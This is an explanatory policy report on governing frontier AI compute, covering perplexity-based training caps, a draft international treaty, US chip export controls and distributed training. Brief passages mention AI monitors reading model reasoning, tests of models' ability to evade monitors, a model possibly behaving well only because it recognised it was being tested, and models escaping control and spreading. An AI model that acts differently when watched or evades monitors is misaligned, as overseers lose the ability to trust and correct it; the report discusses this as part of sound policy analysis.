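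Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 instead, 机器之心 reports. The company has also drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The draft classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and the investor David Sacks objects that it would eventually cover much smaller startups, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

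He is probably right that startups will reach it. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours on the 16-bit assumptions used earlier. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A revenue test like California's would spare most startups, including a small company with a dangerous model.

### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's leaders want to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test document, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Averaging over n tokens gives:

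log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.7 means the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.7 is about 2.

Pachocki suggests that developers voluntarily commit to shared, temporary caps, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these caps until they had made a specified advance in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, quoted there in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone, because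 so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

A limit of this kind could apply very soon. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, where a lower score is better. Its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, and an unreleased one scored 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) found that the score has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. If that continued, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two or three months and to 0.68 in four.

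Kaplan agrees that developers need shared measures and published Anthropic's scores in reply. But he objects that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. He compared the scores of OpenAI's models with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. 机器之心 reproduces this comparison.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
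|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, in Anthropic's figures, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical perplexity while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

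Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate. A developer could change the end of pretraining so that the model predicts text slightly worse, then make up the difference in reinforcement learning. Customers would not notice, because they buy the finished product. Making a model look weaker on tests of ability is riskier, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results.

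Kaplan's third objection is that a company that had reached the limit would probably rely on heavier reinforcement learning instead, which he considers the more dangerous stage of training. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and if one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training strengthens that behaviour. He compares four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. The larger and better pretrained the model, the less it misbehaved in automated audits, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

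Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. On the other side, OpenAI has found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

Different companies' models are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any common limit than they are. Measuring prediction per character would remove that distortion, but companies would still have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on.

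Most of these objections apply to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's general ability and its ability to evade monitors, along with a measure of how much of a company's research is done by AI. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees. All of these measures require a trained model and a developer willing to let others examine it. Compute is a cruder guide to danger, but a regulator can demand an estimate of it before training starts and compare that estimate with the chips the developer owns or rents.

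## A draft treaty to cap training worldwide

Officials can check a developer's estimate against its chips only if they know where the chips are. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require nearly all AI chips to be tracked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, whereas the European and Californian thresholds do not cap training.

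The treaty would have to apply almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition open to all countries. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a long record of making AI systems do what people intend. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for this today, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and information sharing.

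### What developers could still train

| Training | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

The cap is very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. The 15,000 H100s that 20 MW can power would reach the cap in two days. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, partly because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

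For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The inspectorate could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions, including for runs above the cap, for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

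The limit on further training targets models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could forbid extensive retraining. The articles do not specify whether several runs of just under 10^23 FLOP on one model would be counted together, as they would under European law.

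### Registering clusters of about 20 kW

Sixteen H100s fill two of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers, which together draw up to 20.4 kW. That is about a thousandth of the 20 MW in the data centre moratorium bill, and roughly the power of a single dense rack as defined in the bill. Cooling and other losses bring the total to about 30 kW. A 20 MW site needs a substation, but the electricity supply of a typical large American house could run the two servers. GB200 chips would need only about 10 kW for the same speed. Because the treaty limits computing speed, more efficient chips would not loosen its limit as they would a limit in megawatts.

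Scher and colleagues chose this size so that nobody could reach the cap on unregistered hardware in a practical time. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, while the 16-bit assumptions used earlier give five years. The lower threshold, at which monitoring should begin, is easier to evade. On their figures, the same 16 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP, ten times that threshold, in about ten weeks without inspectors knowing the chips existed.

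The greater danger is that people would link many small clusters. A thousand clusters of exactly 16 H100s would have about as much computing power as a 20 MW site, and could reach the cap in about two days if they lost no time communicating. The draft therefore treats chips, wherever they are, as one cluster if their owners have "networked" them "to perform workloads together". It also does so if the machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. This definition is much clearer than the moratorium bill's "otherwise connected", although inspectors would still have to find the links.

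The draft treaty would also require registration of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit would make it harder to train a large model by linking unregistered clusters, even if nobody detected the linking. In ordinary data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model, and training a model of GPT-4's size can take 10.8 terabytes, about eight times what an unregistered cluster could have. Smaller models would still fit, and large ones might too if engineers found efficient ways to divide them among distant sites.

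### Consolidating chips and inspecting rivals

Registered chips would have to be in facilities that inspectors could visit. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, under their present owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

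The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to finish this work, but an appendix allows much longer. Under the appendix's timetable, authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, then spend about two years finding the rest. The slower timetable is more believable, because Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be "quite difficult" to find. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, where official sales records would miss them.

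Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites. Governments would rely more on sales records, interviews, informers and sting operations to find two or three servers in an office. A university department with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare them and probably send them elsewhere, even if nobody suspected it of anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals would notice the rule, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is a fair point about hobbyists, but many laboratories and small companies can afford three servers.

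At registered sites, inspectors would have to distinguish banned training from permitted inference. One method is to slow the links between chips, because training usually needs much more communication between them than inference does. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training make this less effective. Inspectors could also install cameras or repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If they still could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

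Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 mechanisms for governing AI compute and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. These include tamper-resistant counters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. By one estimate Ansari cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip controls, then another four years to deploy them widely. Existing software can recognise training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The draft treaty could begin without the new chips because it puts inspectors inside the data centres, but both powers would have to accept a rival's staff there for years.

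Each power would also use its own spies and satellites and receive everything the inspectorate learned. Any country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must agree to each inspection by consensus. As written, either could therefore veto an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. If China or the United States vetoed an inspection, the other would be left with its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could apply.

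### Bans on research

AI can become more capable under a cap on compute if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a single H100 could do what 27 can do now, and clusters far too small to require registration would become dangerous. Governments would have to track individual chips and eventually people's home computers, which they consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, made training about seven times as efficient, an improvement that would take about two years at the usual pace.

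The draft treaty would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Countries would have to stop people within their borders from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

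The draft treaty also lists distributed and decentralised training, where new methods would let somebody build superintelligence outside monitored sites. The same methods would let universities train harmless models on pooled machines, but others could misuse a published technique whatever the researcher intended. The inspectorate would have to decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision.

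To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Watching those people might well expose a large secret project. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without attracting attention.

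Nuclear secrecy offers some precedent for a ban on AI research. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech. Its best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Court could rule. A ban on AI research would raise the same question and affect far more people.

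Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as necessary. They make a good case that a compute cap would fail without the ban, but their case that governments could enforce it is much weaker. If the ban only slowed progress, the inspectorate would have to keep lowering its thresholds and searching for smaller clusters.

### What governments might be unable to undo

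Supporters of the treaty also have to explain why governments should act before they know that AI is dangerous enough to justify acting. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that wait until they know may no longer be able to act. Barnett helped write the draft treaty, but also addresses this argument to governments that do not want a halt today and might want one later.

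Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors can concentrate on large sites until someone trains a dangerous model, after which they must also watch every cluster that could run a copy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of a cluster too small to require registration under the draft treaty.

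Deleting the model would not solve this problem. Developers train on many machines at once and save copies along the way, and someone inside the company might keep one. Even a government that destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival, because nobody has found a way to verify deletion. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

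The paper examines 15 developments that could make restraint harder and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states lack the will to enforce limits |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread untracked; new chip production becomes untrackable; distributed training improves; research bans fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between the powers change |
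| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; new approaches need less training compute; a developer trains a dangerous model; its weights become public; a dangerous model spreads and runs by itself |

Most of the reversible items depend on political decisions, which a frightened government might change quickly. Barnett's rating for distributed training looks optimistic because technical knowledge is much harder to take back. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the size at which clusters must be registered, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for suspicious traffic. These measures might make distributed training harder to use, but nobody could withdraw the methods that companies and smaller groups have already published.

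For now, Barnett recommends less drastic steps than a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip factories in a few countries and encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying it. A government could take these steps without deciding whether superintelligence is close. But more renting would give the largest cloud companies more control over who can use AI hardware.

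Barnett also argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. But for the same reason, it is hard to know how much restriction is enough, or whether that point has already passed. The draft treaty places fairly light limits on inference because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to speed the arrival of superintelligence. If Sanders and Casar are right that today's models can already automate AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people use those models for, which is much more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

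### Who would hold the power

The treaty would give the United States and China a great deal of authority over other countries. The two could amend it by agreement between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. In an emergency, the inspectorate's director could immediately change compute limits or extend the research ban, and these changes could last up to 30 days without the Council's approval. The US and Chinese governments would also learn where other countries kept their AI chips and what those countries' researchers were doing.

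Established companies could gain too, because they would face little new competition. They could keep selling models they had trained with hundreds of times the permitted compute, but a newcomer could not legally train a comparable one from scratch. The limit on further training would, however, stop the companies improving those models much. Some supporters of decentralised training want to spread control of AI among many participants, and the research ban could prevent them from developing the methods to do it.

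Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities, and they argue that narrow rules and openness would limit abuse. They also consider the alternative more dangerous, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence and, through it, everyone else. This could happen only if a superintelligence can be controlled, which they think is unlikely with current methods. Readers who are unsure whether it can be controlled may still worry about both outcomes. But these arguments would do little to protect a dissident whose government uses the treaty to justify monitoring computer scientists.

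### Countries that refuse to join

Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member states, which gives them some reason to cooperate. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and would remain open to attack if it later broke the limits.

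AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that suppliers could enforce such a boycott. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to obtain, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient. Smugglers already move advanced chips, and Chinese companies may eventually match the Western and Taiwanese firms that lead the industry. This objection is weaker against a treaty that includes China, because the treaty would also bind the most likely alternative supplier. Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced chips, would also have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

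The threat of force is harder to defend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues insist that their treaty must not fail in this way even once. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent for using force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and a government that doubted the danger of superintelligence would be unlikely to take that risk.

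### Does governing AI mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects treating AI as a separate thing to govern. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he describes it as one use of a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He calls that whole system "distributed computing", and distributed training is a tiny part of it. After examining five earlier proposals, he concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he adds that such control would harm free expression and competition, and that the people who propose it might come to regret the power they had created.

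The draft treaty covers all four parts of Mueller's system. It registers chips, opens training data to inspectors, restricts software techniques and includes fast network links in its definition of a cluster. "Total control" is still an exaggeration, because phones, ordinary office computers and small AI clusters would be exempt from registration. But those exemptions depend on the research ban. If algorithms kept improving, officials would have to extend the treaty to smaller, more ordinary machines, and it would resemble what Mueller describes.

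Mueller would regulate particular applications of machine learning instead. AI Frontiers favours a similar approach through existing bodies, such as those that oversee medicines and aviation. This would require far less surveillance, and regulators already know a good deal about the risks in their fields. But it would do little about a general-purpose system that escaped its developer's control before anyone had put it to a regulated use.

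Mueller does not accept that danger as a basis for policy, and in *The Myth of AGI* traces fears about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking, to three related fallacies. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their treaty, so they need to show only that the chance is well above zero, not that disaster is likely. They give a short account of why AI systems are hard to control, and cite warnings from company leaders and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

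## US export controls on AI chips

No government has adopted such a treaty, but the United States already controls who may buy the most advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a Commerce Department licence to export them to China. The main motive is rivalry with China rather than fear of losing control of AI. The rules do not limit the size of the models that companies may train, including Chinese companies that can get the hardware.

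### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export controls. It tightened the original 2022 rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination, the buyer and the intended use.

The Bureau measures performance by total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles:

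TPP = speed × bits

The H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic but has the same TPP, so the choice of number format makes little difference. A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category at a TPP of 4,800. Some slower chips also fall into it if their performance is high relative to their area.

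The strictest rules on destination cover Macau and the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau confirmed on 31 May that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, wherever the buyer itself is, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. This requirement dates from 2023, but exporters had begun to doubt it after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the broader AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that separate bans cover military, missile and drone uses.

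The Bureau of Industry and Security can also grant licences. In January 2026 it set out conditions for selling chips to China such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Sales to China may not exceed half of sales to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and applicants must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that these sales will help China develop better models and that the policy is hard to enforce.

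### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet, by sending its code and data to a data centre that runs the job and returns the results. The Bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy H100s and legally rent them to a company in Shanghai that could not have imported them.

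Chinese companies made heavy use of NVIDIA chips outside China. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese provider.

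Only the very largest models would take orders of magnitude more chips to train than INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells, although Tan relays the argument that this number is enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. If the chips are as fast as B200s and run at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in eight weeks and match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in less than three. On the same assumptions, Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about three months.

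### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau published a rule to close this gap, with immediate effect. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments.

The rule regulates the sale of the chips instead of the rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, anyone who exports advanced AI chips or transfers them abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is a fairly small amount of hardware:

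| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 330 |

The servers for 760 H100s draw about 1 MW, a twentieth of the limit in the data centre moratorium bill, and would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. INF Tech's chips amount to about seven times the new threshold and Tencent's to 45 times.

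The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, although the seller must report the sale. They must still follow the limit on serving Chinese customers.

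| Planned use of the chips | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company serves local customers in Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company serves local customers in Malaysia | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| An American company in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese company in Japan rents 15,000 B200s to a Chinese firm | Yes, because of the customer |
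| A Japanese company in Japan rents 500 H100s to its only Chinese customer | No, because the total is under 12 million TPP |
| An American company in Texas rents 15,000 B200s to a Chinese firm | No, because the chips stay in the United States |

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers data centres that buy chips for permitted work and later rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January and could still revise the rule.

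### Splitting a rental among several data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one system. A digital connection is enough, so a cloud company that divided a Chinese customer's 15,000 chips among fifty towns and ran them as one system would have to count them all towards the threshold.

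How the threshold applies is less clear when the customer divides the training across providers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and trains one model on all 7,000. Each provider is below the threshold if it has no other such customers. The developer's software connects the sites during training, but the providers do not balance workloads or replicate data among themselves, and each may be unaware of the other nine. If the sites do not count as linked, the developer could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks, assuming no time is lost to communication.

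Even with a clear definition, providers would still have to identify their customers. Tan notes that a developer can hide its ownership behind shell companies and disguise its location with a virtual private network. The rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. But reviews by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, suggest that the Bureau already struggles to enforce its controls on physical shipments.

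### American data centres and the case for leaving access open

Renting chips inside the United States remains possible because the Bureau regulates exports, and a chip sale between American companies for domestic use is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting the Bureau control remote use directly. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate has its own version, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud services too narrowly. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

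Tan suggests that earlier governments may have left rental open on purpose. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that trains a model in Texas may reveal much about its work. Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres outside the United States for the same reason. The November rule might push some of them towards American data centres, where the agencies could see more but the companies would still get computing power.

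Tan also describes cloud controls as a measure that Washington can use only once. Using them early encourages China to make its own chips and leaves the United States with less to threaten in a later crisis. China can also retaliate. After Washington extended export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing limited exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. But controls that Washington only threatens to impose do not slow Chinese training runs, and companies such as Tencent were already renting enough chips to train very large models.

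Data centres in Southeast Asia might turn to Chinese chips if American ones come with too many conditions. Tan thinks a large-scale switch is unlikely soon, because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export.

### Trump's proposal to keep data centres at home

Hale (2026) reports in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* that President Trump wants to go further and ban American companies from building AI data centres in foreign countries. The proposal has no legal force. It conflicts with the November rule, which treats American ownership as a reason to allow chips into Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, and with the administration's policy of encouraging other countries to use American AI technology.

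The security benefit would depend on what happened to remote access. American officials could inspect domestic sites more easily, and foreign governments could not seize the chips. But as long as Chinese companies may rent from American data centres, moving more computing to the United States would put more of it outside the November rule. Foreign companies might also use whatever chips they could obtain to build the data centres that American companies had to abandon.

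### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip is abroad, its owner can move or resell it without telling the Bureau. Location verification is a proposed way to detect this. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the server were in Singapore, a chip in the same city could reply almost at once, while a reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip.

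A busy network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply would justify an inspection but would not prove smuggling. Making a distant chip seem close is harder, because nobody can make the signal travel faster. A smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it in another machine at the approved location, or disconnect the chip and hope that officials ignored the missing replies.

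The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported AI chips. NVIDIA has since developed optional software that lets data centres check where their chips are. Morrison Foerster's list of the November rule's main changes does not include a location verification requirement. Location checks could expose smuggling but would not have stopped INF Tech from renting chips in Indonesia, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. To control rentals, officials need to know who is using a chip as well as where it is.

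### Do chip controls still work when training is spread out?

Kryś and colleagues are right that chip controls still matter, since distributed training needs as much computation as any other kind. A developer with a tenth of the chips needs at least ten times as long, wherever the chips are. But the need to put the chips in one place used to make the controls more effective. A few hundred smuggled chips in each of a hundred places were of little use for training a large model, and a single site big enough to hold them all might attract attention. Better distributed training makes scattered chips more useful.

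Smugglers have already obtained many AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the low end of the likely range at 100,000 H100s in China, which could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says that some of the chips may have reached China. The new licences for Southeast Asia might reduce smuggling, but they will not recover chips already in China.

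China also has many older chips that it bought legally. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so NVIDIA designed the H800 for China with the H100's computing speed but slower links. The Bureau extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Its engineers adapted their software to the slower links, much as developers of distributed training must do over longer distances.

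Chips too slow to need an export licence are a weaker substitute for controlled chips. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000. Eight of them roughly match an H100 but use more than three times as much electricity, so a developer relying on them would need a much larger power supply, which would make the developer easier to find.

American law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, because it limits how those factories can show that a chip is not controlled. The US government has much less power over chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. Tan reports that the Chinese government is pressing its technology companies to use domestic chips and has shown little enthusiasm for the H200s that Trump is willing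 to sell. If Chinese factories can make enough domestic chips, American controls will matter less, however developers arrange their training.

Better algorithms also make every chip that has got past the controls more useful. Chip controls do little to stop trained models from spreading. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the November rule removed that requirement before the government enforced it.

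## Training one model across several large data centres

Even companies that can buy all the chips they want may struggle to find enough electricity in one place to run them. They can instead split a model's training across several sites, which is called distributed training. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centres, and Microsoft has linked two campuses about 1,100 km apart so that both can be used to train the same model.

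### Why companies link sites

On current trends, the largest training clusters could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* That is more than the capacity of America's largest power station. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, has said that some sites could easily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Even the highest-capacity American power lines carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

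Large grid connections are also slow to arrange. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build lines and substations for a single very large customer, because an AI company might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. Some developers start with their own gas turbines, but generating a gigawatt this way needs something like a major gas pipeline.

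Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland runs only when local demand peaks and produces about 2% of what it could each year, which leaves roughly 780 MW idle most of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to new data centres if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered around the country, so a company that wants to use it to train one model has to make distant sites work together.

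### Data parallelism step by step

The usual way to do this is data parallelism:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The company divides the next batch of training data among the sites, giving more to those with more chips.
3. Each site runs its share through the model and calculates a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly.
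4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them, weighting each by the amount of data behind it.
5. Every site makes the same small adjustment to its copy, and the next batch begins.

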